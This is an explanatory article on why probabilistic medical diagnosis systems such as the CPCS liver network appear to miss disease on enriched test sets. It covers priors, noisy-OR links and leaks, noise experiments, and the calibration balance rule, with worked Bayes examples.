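# How the mix of cases in a test set makes probabilistic diagnosis systems appear to miss disease

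## How a probabilistic system reaches a diagnosis, and how it is tested

A probabilistic diagnosis system is a computer program that takes in a patient's known symptoms, signs and test results and returns a probability for each disease it covers. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013) cites a model that Ledley and Lusted published in 1959 as an early example. By about 1990, researchers had systems that covered more than 500 diseases of internal medicine.

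Every probabilistic diagnosis system starts from an assumed prior, the probability it gives a disease before it receives any findings. It then uses the findings to calculate a posterior probability. Evaluators run the system on a test set of cases whose true diagnoses they already know. Disease is often far more common in these sets than the assumed priors would suggest, and the systems then tend to give disappointingly low probabilities to diseases that are present. Arithmetic can show whether this is a fault in the system or a result of how the evaluators chose their cases, and it is easiest to follow with one patient and one test.

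### One patient, one test

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding points to a disease. It is the probability of the finding in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it.

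*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a National Academies volume on diagnostic technology, gives a worked example. A clinician puts the chance that a patient has coronary artery disease at 0.30 and orders an exercise test. The test is positive in 70% of people with the disease and in 15% of people without it. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.70/0.15, or 4.67. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. If the test had been negative, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.30/0.85, or 0.35, and the probability would have fallen to 0.13.

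The same test leads to very different conclusions in patients with different priors:

| Patient | Assumed prior | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with typical angina | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Man with atypical angina | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| The patient above | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Person without symptoms, at screening | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |

When there are several findings, their likelihood ratios multiply. If the patient with odds of 2 to 1 has a further finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 6 to 1 and the probability 0.86. This works only if the findings are independent of each other both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't, and according to the chapter, people seldom check that in practice. The prior enters the calculation only once, however many findings follow, but a low prior can still take strong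 evidence to overcome. A disease with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs findings whose likelihood ratios multiply to 999 before its probability reaches one half.

### Many diseases, many findings

Real patients can have several diseases at once, and most findings have several possible causes. To handle this, researchers use a belief network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached to the arrows. In the simplest medical version, the diseases sit in an upper row and the findings in a lower one, and an arrow runs from each disease to every finding it can cause. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 2013) describes one of the largest, QMR-DT, with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows. (The work dates from around 1990 but, like most papers on these early networks, went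 online much later.) The network treats every disease and finding as either present or absent, and it assumes that having one disease makes no other disease more or less likely.

A finding with ten possible causes raises a practical problem. The causes can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and nobody can supply a probability for each. The noisy-OR rule cuts the number to one per cause. Each disease that is present gets its own independent chance to produce the finding, and the finding stays absent only if every one of them fails. The chance that a given disease would produce the finding by itself is the link probability. Henrion (2013), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, adds a leak probability, the chance that the finding turns up with none of the modelled diseases present. As a formula:

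P(finding absent) = (1 − leak) × (1 − link₁) × (1 − link₂) × …

with one link term for each disease that is present.

As an example with invented but plausible numbers, an enlarged liver might have a leak of 0.02, a link of 0.80 from disease A and a link of 0.50 from disease B. With neither disease, the chance of an enlarged liver is 0.02. With A alone it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.20), or 0.80. With B alone it is 0.51, and with both it is 0.90.

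By these figures, an enlarged liver has a likelihood ratio for A of about 40 (0.80 divided by 0.02) in a patient known not to have B. In a patient known to have B, the ratio drops to about 1.8 (0.90 divided by 0.51), because B already accounts for the enlarged liver. Researchers call this explaining away. Heckerman and Shwe compared a noisy-OR network, which behaves this way, with a model in which diseases do not compete to explain a finding. On one difficult published case, the noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above one half, while the other model gave 43 diseases a probability that high.

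The leak also has a large effect on the likelihood ratio. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.20, so that livers are often enlarged for reasons outside the network, lowers the ratio for A (with B absent) from 40 to about 4. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, treat the leak as one more cause that is always present. This is convenient because the leak stands for everything the builders left out.

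*Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) argues that the noisy-OR rule is right for medicine because a disease is, more or less by definition, enough on its own to cause its symptoms. The rule assumes that causes never cancel one another, so it doesn't cover a condition that hides the signs of another.

Summing over every combination of diseases in the network would give a posterior probability, but Shwe and Cooper estimated that, for 534 diseases, this would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years on a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second. Their program instead estimates the probability by sampling combinations and weighting each one by how well it fits the patient's findings.

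### Where the numbers come from

The link probabilities in QMR-DT come from an older knowledge base whose builders had rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how often each disease produces each finding. Shwe and Cooper turned the ratings into probabilities from 0.025 to 0.985. The knowledge base had nothing that corresponded to a prior, so the team took the priors from national statistics on about 192,000 patients discharged from American short-stay hospitals in 1984. Henrion's version breaks the discharge figures down by age and sex.

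Hospital discharge counts are easy to obtain and cover many diseases. But they include only people who were ill enough to be admitted, so they are unrepresentative if the system is meant for a general practitioner's office.

A clinic's own records better reflect the patients it will see next, though a single clinic may have few cases of any rare disease. Expert judgement fills the gaps. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* says that clinicians estimate a prior by trying to recall similar patients and what share of them had the disease, which is so hard that the answer is "largely guesswork". Memorable cases come to mind too easily. Published studies don't always help, because specialists write many of them about patients who had already been referred with the disease.

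Experts can be much better at estimating how often a disease produces a finding. In *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) compared nearly 1,000 such estimates, made by three heart specialists for newborns with heart disease, with 200 real cases. They also combined the specialists' judgement with patient records. The specialists thought that 30 to 40% of babies with one heart defect would grunt, and the researchers treated this as equivalent to having seen 32 grunting babies among 91. In the following year's data, 7 of 19 such babies grunted. Adding these gives 39 out of 110, or 0.355, which is almost the same as the specialists' original estimate. The same method would work for a prior.

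### Why test sets hold so much disease

Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000 and an evaluator collects 1,000 consecutive patients. On average, one of them has the disease, and the chance that none does is more than one in three. With only one diseased patient, the share of diseased patients that the system catches can only be 0% or 100%. The evaluator would need about 100,000 records, each with a confirmed diagnosis, to get 100 diseased patients.

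So evaluators use enrichment, deliberately putting more diseased cases in the test set than would occur naturally. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, says a trial in live practice may be impractical when prevalence is very low. It describes an enriched collection of past cases as a possible substitute, but warns that enrichment will probably change how the doctors reading the images perform.

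Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, used two Swedish collections of breast screening examinations, one natural and one enriched with cancers. The natural cohort had about 41,000 examinations, of which 867 (2.1%) were from women with cancer. The enriched collection had about 46,000, of which 7,790 (17%) were from women with cancer. It therefore provided nine times as many cancers with only slightly more examinations to read. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a British team that used two separate sets. One mirrored the screening population, with 26,000 women and 526 cancers, and the other contained only cancers, so that there would be enough of each type to count.

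### Two scores called the "true positive rate"

In most of medicine, the true positive rate is another name for sensitivity. The evaluator sets a cut-off probability, counts every patient above it as positive, and reports the share of diseased patients above it. Specificity, the true negative rate, is the share of disease-free patients below the cut-off.

The 1996 paper *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013) defines the true positive rate without a cut-off, as the average posterior probability that the system gives a disease in the cases that have it. This differs from the usual meaning, so "true-positive score" is a safer name. The matching true-negative score is the average probability that the system gives to the absence of a disease in cases that lack it.

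The true-positive score and sensitivity can differ greatly. If ten patients with a disease each get a probability of 0.40, the true-positive score is 0.40, but sensitivity is 0% with a cut-off at 0.50 and 100% with a cut-off at 0.30. The right cut-off depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a patient with a suspected clot in the lung whose allergy rules out the definitive scan. Many physicians would start treatment at a probability of 0.05 to 0.10, so they would not consider a probability of 0.40 a missed diagnosis.

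A system can also have a low true-positive score when its probabilities are exactly right. A system is calibrated if, among cases given probability p, a share p have the disease. The heart specialists came close: of 297 events to which they gave a probability between 41 and 50%, 44% happened. If 100 patients have identical findings and 70 of them have a disease, a calibrated system gives each patient a probability of 0.70. Its true-positive score is then 0.70 and its true-negative score is 0.30, and the findings don't justify any other probability. Averaged over all 100 patients, the probability it gives to the correct answer is 0.58, whereas a system that declared all 100 certainly diseased would average 0.70. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can give a higher score to the wrong probabilities in this way.

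A model's calibration depends on the group of patients in which it is measured. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, point out that a model developed where a disease is common, such as a university hospital, may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer, such as a regional hospital.

### The number of sick patients and the kind of patients

A test set's prevalence and its case-mix are easy to confuse. Test prevalence is the share of cases in the set that have the disease. Case-mix is the kinds of patients in the set: how severe their disease is, what other conditions they have, and what the patients without the disease have instead.

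*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment that changed prevalence but kept the test cases the same. Researchers slipped 100 mammography cases one at a time into a normal screening workload, where about 1% of cases were cancers. Months later, they showed radiologists the same 100 cases as a batch in which half were cancers. The second reading also differed from the first in that it took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

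Two test sets can have the same prevalence but a different case mix. For example, two sets for the exercise test might each contain 50 people with heart disease and 50 without, a prevalence of 50%. The first takes its heart patients from a surgical waiting list and its healthy people from volunteers, while the second takes everyone from a chest-pain clinic. The test will look better on the first set, because advanced disease is easier to detect and healthy volunteers produce fewer false positives.

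Outside such designs, the two usually shift together. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* describes a model for chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women, developed in an American group where 9.81% had the disease. When the model was applied in a Chinese hospital with a cut-off of 0.0981, its sensitivity was 36.9%. In that hospital, 17.08% of the women had the disease, 2.76 times as many as the model's probabilities implied, so its average probability was about 6%, lower than the 9.81% rate in the American group. Higher prevalence alone should have raised the average, because sick women tend to get higher probabilities than healthy ones. Something about the patients, or about how the hospital recorded them, must also have differed.

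A system can be right about the population its priors describe and still appear to miss disease on a test set, and evaluators cannot tell why from the true-positive score alone. In a nearly pure example from 1996, the liver-disease network that Henrion and colleagues were studying seemed to underdiagnose simulated patients whose findings came from the network's own probabilities.

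## The liver-disease network experiment of 1996

Critics of belief networks had objected that the networks need a great many probabilities, which experts can supply only roughly. To find out how much this imprecision matters, Henrion and colleagues added random error to the probabilities in a medical network and measured how much worse its diagnoses became. They were not studying missed diagnoses, and they gave only one paragraph to the gap between diseases present and diseases absent, which appeared in the baseline results before they added any error.

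### The network and its simulated patients

The network came from CPCS (Computer-based Patient Case Simulation), a program that R. Parker and R. Miller wrote in the mid-1980s. It generated simulated patients with liver and bile disease and graded medical students on how they managed them. CPCS has a layer of bodily states between the diseases and the findings. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (Provan, 2013), a 1995 study of the same network, put online later, gives the example of acute gastritis, which leads to anaemia, which in turn leads to pale skin and a low red blood cell count.

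Pradhan and colleagues converted the program into a belief network with 448 nodes and 908 arrows, which required them to assess more than 560 probabilities. They assigned priors to 74 nodes that represent factors predisposing a patient to disease, and leak probabilities to the other nodes. The assumed prior for a disease with predisposing factors therefore follows from how common the factors are, how strongly they lead to the disease, and the leak probability, rather than being entered directly.

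Calculating with the whole network took too long, so Henrion and colleagues cut three subnetworks out of it. Provan, who used the same three, lists what they contain:

| Subnetwork | Diseases | Intermediate states | Findings | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN2 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 42 |
| BN3 | 3 | 46 | 97 | 146 |
| BN4 | 4 | 80 | 161 | 245 |

Removing a disease from the network leaves its findings without one of their causes, so the team's software raised the leaks to compensate. Suppose enlarged liver has a leak of 0.02 and a link of 0.50 from disease B, whose prior is 0.01. With B removed, the leak becomes 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.50), or about 0.025. This is correct on average when B is as common among patients as its prior implies. In a test set where B is much more common, more patients will have enlarged livers than the new leak implies, and the subnetwork will tend to assign too much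 probability to the diseases it still contains. In the longer article on the project, *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) tested cases containing diseases from outside the subnetwork and found that performance fell modestly.

There were too few real patient records for the experiment, so the team generated patients from the full network by logic sampling. Starting at the top of the network, the computer decides at random whether each predisposing factor is present, using the factor's prior, then whether each disease is present given those factors, and so on down to the findings. Each generated patient's diseases are known for certain. The full network's links, leaks and arrows are also exactly right for these patients, which no evaluator can arrange with real people.

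The team departed from the network's probabilities in one respect. They gave most of the simulated patients one or more diseases, because those cases were more informative about diagnosis. If they had followed the priors, many more patients would have had no disease.

They then revealed each patient's findings in five phases, roughly in the order a doctor would learn them. Phase 1 contains what the patient volunteers, such as pain in the upper abdomen. Phase 2 adds simple examination findings, and the later phases add increasingly expensive and invasive tests, ending in phase 5 with biopsy results such as dying liver cells. Each phase counts as a separate case.

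The full experiment used 273 networks: the three originals, plus ten noisy copies of each for every combination of three noise levels and three kinds of probability. Testing every case on every version of its subnetwork took 291,200 runs, or 3,200 cases across the three subnetworks. That would be about 640 simulated patients if each appeared in all five phases.

### A score of 0.73 for disease present and 0.97 for disease absent

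Without noise, the true-positive score averaged 0.73 and the true-negative score 0.97 over the three subnetworks. Henrion and colleagues concluded that the system was more likely to miss a disease that was present than to report one that was absent. They wrote that this "should be expected", because disease was much more common in the test cases than the priors implied.

The researchers generated their test patients from the network itself, which supports this explanation. A low score on real patients could come from wrong link probabilities, missing arrows or badly recorded findings. With generated patients, the only known mismatch was in how often disease occurred, apart from the approximation involved in cutting out subnetworks. The explanation is still a little imprecise. The true-positive score averages over diseased cases only, so the low prior reduces it, not the number of sick patients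 in the set.

The figure of 0.73 also appears to pool all five phases, since Henrion and colleagues report that the average probability of the true diagnosis reached 0.978 once all the evidence was in. Provan breaks the scores down by phase for diseases that were present:

| Phase | BN2 | BN3 | BN4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
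| 4 | not given | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Averaging within each subnetwork and then across the three gives 0.76, close to the 1996 figure. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from patients the network had little information about. In BN4, the same priors gave a score of 0.80 from the patient's own complaints and almost 1.00 after a biopsy. The match is weaker in phase 5, where Provan's scores average 0.85, well short of 0.978, and neither paper explains the difference.

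BN3 is the exception, and Provan's results for two of its three diseases show why. For ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, the score rose from 0.24 in phase 1 to 0.98 in phase 5. For acute viral hepatitis, it started at 0.0035 and ended at 0.0045. Even with every finding available, including the biopsy, the network gave patients who had hepatitis less than a 1 in 200 chance of having it. Provan does not explain the low score. A small prior must be partly responsible, but the findings in the subnetwork must also have barely distinguished hepatitis from competing diagnoses.

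Provan was testing whether the network's middle layer, on which Parker and Miller had spent two extra person-years, was worth the effort. Provan collapsed the three layers into two by multiplying the links along each path, so that a link of 0.8 from disease to anaemia and one of 0.5 from anaemia to pale skin became a single link of 0.4. The scores hardly changed. In phase 5, BN3 scored 0.669 with three layers and 0.673 with two. Of the two diseases, only hepatitis showed a statistically significant change, and its score rose only from 0.0045 to 0.0118. The low scores therefore persisted despite a fairly drastic change to the network's structure.

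Neither conference paper gives the disease priors or the share of test cases with each disease, so we can't tell from them how far apart the two were. Henrion and colleagues write only that "most" cases contained disease. Provan writes that the priors came from data and refers to the longer article for how the team generated the cases, but that article's abstract gives neither the priors nor the shares. *AIS-BN* (2011), a study of faster ways to calculate with CPCS, says the network contains many extreme probabilities, typically around 1 in 10,000, but this description covers all kinds of probabilities in the network, not just disease priors.

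Provan's hepatitis scores allow a rough estimate of the network's prior for hepatitis. When cases are sampled from a network's own probabilities, those with a disease should on average receive a probability for it at least as high as its prior, because their findings raise that probability more than they lower it. A phase 1 score of 0.0035 therefore suggests a prior no higher than about 1 in 300, though chance variation in a modest number of cases could make this estimate inaccurate. With a prior of 0.0035, the findings would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 285 to raise the probability of hepatitis to 50%.

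At the end of the paper, Henrion and colleagues suggest developing methods to account for differences between the frequency of disease in the test data (the test prevalence), the frequency used to build the network (the assumed prior) and the frequency in actual practice (the target prevalence). They do not propose a method.

### How noise moved the two scores

Adding random error directly to a probability causes trouble. It can push the result above 1 or below 0, and an error of 0.1 is far more serious for a probability of 0.1 than for one of 0.5. Henrion and colleagues therefore added the noise to the logarithm of the odds:

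Lo(p) = log₁₀[p/(1 − p)]

They drew an error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, added it to Lo(p), and converted the result back to a probability. Because the logarithm is to base 10, an error of +1 multiplies the odds by ten and an error of −1 divides them by ten. A probability of 0.80, which has odds of 4, therefore becomes 0.98 or 0.29. They used σ values of 1, 2 and 3. At σ = 3, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by a thousand.

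Noise on this scale should have wrecked the diagnoses, and it did not. The combined score, which averages over diseases present and absent, fell steadily as noise increased, but the falls were modest. Noise in the links did the most damage. When the team looked at the two scores separately, they found that the three kinds of noise had quite different effects:

| Noise added to | True-positive score | True-negative score |
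|---|---|---|
| Links | fell significantly | no detectable change |
| Leaks | no detectable change at σ = 1 or 2 | fell significantly |
| Priors | fell slightly but significantly | fell slightly but significantly |

At σ = 3, performance with noisy leaks or noisy priors dropped sharply.

The explanation rests on the evidence weight, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a single disease and a single finding under the noisy-OR rule, the weights are:

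- finding present: log₁₀{[leak + link × (1 − leak)]/leak}
- finding absent: log₁₀(1 − link)

Both formulas give curves that bend downwards as the link rises, so overestimating a link adds less to the weight than an equal underestimate takes away. In the enlarged liver example, with a leak of 0.02 and a link of 0.80 from disease A, the likelihood ratio when the finding is present is 40, a weight of 1.60. Noise that raises the link to 0.98 increases the weight to 1.69, while noise that lowers it to 0.29 reduces the weight to 1.18. The average of these two weights is 1.43, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 27.

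Link noise also makes a liver of normal size stronger evidence against the disease. Its weight is −0.70 without noise and averages −0.88 over the same two noisy links. So link noise tends to lower the probability of disease whether the finding is present or absent. This lowers the score for diseased patients. It would raise the score for healthy patients, but theirs was already 0.97 and had little room to rise.

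Leak noise has the opposite effect. It changes only the weight of findings that are present, because the leak does not appear in the formula for an absent finding. If noise lowers the leak from 0.02 to 0.002, the likelihood ratio of an enlarged liver rises from 40 to about 390. If noise raises the leak to 0.17, the ratio falls to about 5. The average weight rises slightly, from 1.60 to 1.64. Of every 100 healthy patients, 2 have an enlarged liver for no modelled reason, and in a network with a leak of 0.002, each of those enlarged livers counts as near-proof of disease.

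Roughly estimated links lower the true-positive score, as a low prior does, without changing the true-negative score. On real patients, a true-positive score of 0.73 and a true-negative score of 0.97 could therefore come from either cause. Henrion and colleagues could tell the two apart only because their baseline had no noise in its links.

### A score that rewards overstatement

Henrion and colleagues offer another reason for the network's apparent robustness, which lies in the score itself. Suppose a patient's findings justify a probability q of disease and the system reports p. The expected score is:

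qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p

This is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards when q is above one half, so the system does best by reporting 1, and downwards when q is below one half, so the system does best by reporting 0. With q at 0.7, the honest report scores 0.58 and a report of 1 scores 0.70, as in the earlier example with 100 identical patients. (The paper prints 0.56 for the honest report, a slip in adding 0.49 and 0.09.) With q at 0.2, the honest report scores 0.68 and a report of 0 scores 0.80. This scoring rule is therefore not proper, because a proper rule gives the honest report the best expected score.

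Because the line is straight, errors that cancel on average don't affect the score. Henrion and colleagues compare system A, which always reports 0.7 for such patients, with system B, which reports 1.0 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half. B's reports average 0.7, so both systems score 0.58. The researchers describe B as well calibrated, but by the usual definition it isn't, because 70% of the patients in each half have the disease. With a cut-off at 0.5, B would miss half of the diseased patients and A would miss none.

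The noise in the experiment was not symmetric in this sense, so the researchers also calculated how much it should affect the score. They found that it should have very little effect when the correct posterior is near 0 or 1, where even a large change in the odds barely alters the probability. At σ = 0.3, the largest expected change in the score is about 0.02, at probabilities near 0.25 and 0.75. Many of the posteriors in the experiment were close to 0 or 1, which would have limited the effect of the noise on the average scores.

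Other researchers soon objected to inferring robustness from averages. In the thesis *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks* (2000), which includes a chapter on the subject written with Linda van der Gaag, Coupé argues that inaccurate numbers change how much the probability of the true diagnosis varies, not its average. If noise raises one patient's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.1, the average stays the same, but the second patient may go untreated. Coupé adds that the results came from a single network built on noisy-OR and similar rules. In another network, for congenital heart disease, individual probabilities could greatly affect the answer.

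In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) also question the noise. (A Bayesian network is another name for a belief network.) They argue that differences between kinds of noise may be meaningful only when the noisy values cluster around a single peak. According to the 1996 paper, noise with σ of 1 or more pushes most of the values close to 0 and 1. Every noisy network in the experiment had σ of at least 1, so if Kipersztok and Wang are right, the whole comparison of links, leaks and priors is in doubt. They also consider the average posterior a poor measure when probabilities are near 0 or 1, and propose looking at the ranking of the most probable causes instead. Some of the three aircraft-fault networks they tested were more sensitive to imprecise numbers than people had believed.

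Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, agree that noise with two peaks may no longer represent a plausible range around an expert's estimate, as it was meant to. But on a small example network about brain tumours, they got much the same results from log-odds noise as from a more conventional kind. They caution that the example has no truly extreme probabilities, and CPCS has many.

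The criticism of the noise does not affect the baseline scores of 0.73 and 0.97, which were measured without noise. Coupé's point about averages does apply to them. A true-positive score of 0.73 might mean that the network gave every diseased patient a probability of about 0.73, or that it gave most of them a probability near 1 and the rest a very low one. Provan's figures for cholangitis and hepatitis suggest that BN3, at least, was closer to the second case.

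### Hepar II, a network with priors from its own patients

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the noise experiment with real patients on Hepar II, a different liver network that covers 11 diseases and 61 findings. Oniśko built its structure from the medical literature and about 50 hours of interviews with three specialists. Its probabilities came from the records of a gastroenterology clinic in Warsaw, which had kept a database of liver patients since 1990, with final diagnoses confirmed by tissue examination. The study used a version of the database with 699 records.

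Oniśko and Druzdzel tested the network on the same 699 records. For each record, they estimated the probabilities from the other 698, added noise, and ran the network on the patient they had left out, so that it was never tested on a patient it had learned from. If 70 of the 699 patients had a certain disease, its assumed prior would be 69/698 (9.9%) when the network was diagnosing one of them, and its prevalence in the test set would be 70/699 (10.0%). This design largely excludes the mismatch that Henrion and colleagues had built into their cases, though the priors would still be wrong for a general practitioner's office.

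The researchers first used the 1996 team's measure, the average posterior probability of the true diagnosis, and raised σ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The average rose as the noise increased, so by this measure a network with badly corrupted numbers scored better than the original.

Oniśko and Druzdzel think the likely cause is that noise raised the priors. Each of the 11 diseases is fairly uncommon, and symmetric noise in the log-odds raises small probabilities on average. For example, if the odds of a 0.01 prior move by a factor of ten either way, the prior becomes 0.09 or 0.001, and the average of those is about 0.05. The higher priors then raise the posteriors.

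In the CPCS experiment, noisy priors had slightly lowered the true-positive score, but the two results need not conflict. Multiplying or dividing the prior odds by ten does the same to the posterior odds. A posterior of 0.10 becomes 0.53 or 0.01, an average of 0.27, while a posterior of 0.90 becomes 0.99 or 0.47, an average of 0.73. Noise in the prior therefore raises low posteriors and lowers high ones on average, and the true-positive score changes accordingly. CPCS gave many diseased patients probabilities near 1. If Hepar II gave most of its patients' true diagnoses probabilities below one half, noise would raise its score.

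Oniśko and Druzdzel looked at a handful of individual patients and found that noise changed the order of the diseases as well as their probabilities, so a different disease could become the most probable. They therefore switched to a simpler measure, the percentage of patients whose most probable diagnosis was correct. They applied it to Hepar II and to seven smaller networks they had built from public medical datasets.

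On this measure, noise reduced accuracy in all eight networks. The loss was slight below a σ of about 0.2 and grew above it. The researchers also tried two kinds of biased noise. Overconfident noise, which moves probability from the smallest value in each set to the largest, reduced accuracy very little. Underconfident noise, which evens the probabilities out, reduced it the most. In Hepar II, noise in the laboratory results mattered most, and noise in the disease nodes was also important. The researchers attribute the contrast with 1996 mainly to the change of measure. They think a difference between the networks may also have contributed, though less. CPCS uses noisy-OR rules throughout, while something similar fits only about half of Hepar II's nodes.

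Hepar II made many errors even with matching priors. In an earlier paper, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Oniśko and Druzdzel report that its top diagnosis was correct for 59.5% of patients when they rounded its probabilities to the nearest hundredth. The correct diagnosis was among the top four for 84.4%. So even without a mismatch in prevalence, a system's top diagnosis can be wrong for about two patients in five, because liver diseases resemble one another and the model is imperfect.

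The same paper shows one way a network's probabilities can make it miss disease outright. When the researchers rounded every probability to the nearest tenth, 400 of the network's 2,139 probabilities became zero and accuracy fell from 59.5% to 29.5%. If a disease's prior is exactly zero, its posterior stays at zero whatever the findings. When the researchers replaced each zero with a tiny positive number, accuracy returned to 58.2%. Using 0.01 or 0.0001 as the replacement made little difference.

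## Separating the assumed prior from the test set: two worked examples

The gap between a diagnosis system's scores for diseases that are present and diseases that are absent doesn't close when the system is tested on patients who have the disease exactly as often as its prior implies. This contradicts Henrion and colleagues' explanation of their network's 1996 scores, 0.73 for present diseases and 0.97 for absent ones. They blamed the gap on test cases that held far more disease than the priors implied. Some algebra from research on the fairness of risk scores explains why the gap remains, and two small examples with invented numbers show what a test set rich in disease changes. The examples and the reading of the 1996 scores that follows them are original calculations, not published results.

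### The balance rule

Suppose a calibrated system assesses 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. It gives 50 of the 1,000 a probability of 0.30. Because the system is calibrated, 15 of those 50 have the disease, and their probabilities also add up to 15 (50 × 0.30). At every other probability value, the number of patients with the disease likewise equals the sum of their group's probabilities, so the probabilities for all 1,000 patients add up to 100, the total number with the disease.

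Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use the same fact to find bugs in statistical software. They simulate cases from a model's own prior and compare the program's posteriors with that prior. Exact posteriors must average to the prior, so if the program's posteriors don't, it contains a mistake. They warn against testing a program on true values that the tester has picked, because a correct program can then look wrong and a faulty one can look right. An evaluator who adds extra disease cases to a test set is picking the true values in this way.

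Since the probabilities add up to the right total, any probability that the system fails to give to sick patients must have gone to healthy ones. Write π for the prior, TP for the true-positive score and TN for the true-negative score. Per patient in the population, the sick contribute π × TP to the total and the healthy contribute (1 − π)(1 − TN), and together these equal π. Rearranging gives the balance rule:

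π(1 − TP) = (1 − π)(1 − TN)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) derives an equivalent equation as a step in a proof about groups with different rates of an outcome such as reoffending. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives it in almost this form, and calls 1 − TP the generalized false-negative rate and 1 − TN the generalized false-positive rate.

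With a prior of 0.10, there are nine healthy patients for every sick one. A calibrated system's total shortfall in probability among the sick equals its total excess among the healthy, so the average shortfall must be nine times the average excess. With a prior of 0.01, it must be 99 times as large. Any calibrated system that isn't perfect will therefore score lower on a disease when it is present than when it is absent if fewer than half the patients have it, even without enrichment. If more than half have it, the system will score lower when the disease is absent.

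Pleiss and colleagues plot the two error rates against each other. For a given prior, every calibrated system falls on a straight line. The line runs from a system that ignores the findings and gives everyone the prior to a perfect system, with both scores at 1. If the prior is 0.10, the system that ignores the findings has a true-positive score of 0.10 and a true-negative score of 0.90. Better evidence moves a system along the line toward the perfect end and raises both scores, so a calibrated system can't get a higher true-positive score by accepting a lower true-negative one.

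There is another way to see where the gap comes from. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, works out the average probability in each group from the spread of probabilities over the whole population. Stern has models of future illness in mind, but the algebra holds for any calibrated probability. If SD is the standard deviation of the probabilities, then:

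- average probability among the sick: π + SD²/π
- average probability among the healthy: π − SD²/(1 − π)

The average probability of disease starts at the prior, π, in both groups, and should end at 1 among the sick and 0 among the healthy. The findings move both groups the same fraction of the way, SD²/[π(1 − π)], which Stern calls the coefficient of discrimination. With a prior of 0.10 and a fraction of one half, the average rises to 0.55 among the sick and falls to 0.05 among the healthy, and the sick score lower only because they started further from the right answer.

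### Example one: more sick patients of the same kind

A system covers one disease, with an assumed prior of 0.10, and uses one finding. The finding is present in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so its likelihood ratio is 9. A patient with the finding gets a posterior probability of 0.50, and a patient without it gets 0.012. The two scores are:

- TP = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.451
- TN = 1 − (0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.012) = 0.939

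An evaluator first tests the system on 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, a mix that matches the prior, and then on an enriched set of 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. The table also shows results for a prior of 0.50. Its last column is the average probability the system assigns to the correct answer across all patients in the set.

| Assumed prior | Sick / healthy | TP | TN | Probabilities add up to | Pooled average |
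|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 / 900 | 0.451 | 0.939 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 0.10 | 100 / 100 | 0.451 | 0.939 | 51 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 100 / 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 100 / 900 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 244 | 0.82 |

Enrichment changes neither score, because each is an average over only one group. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) makes the same point about sensitivity and specificity. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) prove more generally that copying sick or healthy cases leaves a measure unchanged if and only if the measure depends solely on how the probabilities are distributed within each group.

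Extra sick patients do make the true-positive score more precise. With 10 sick patients, the score would typically differ from 0.451 by about 0.05 because of chance, compared with about 0.015 with 100.

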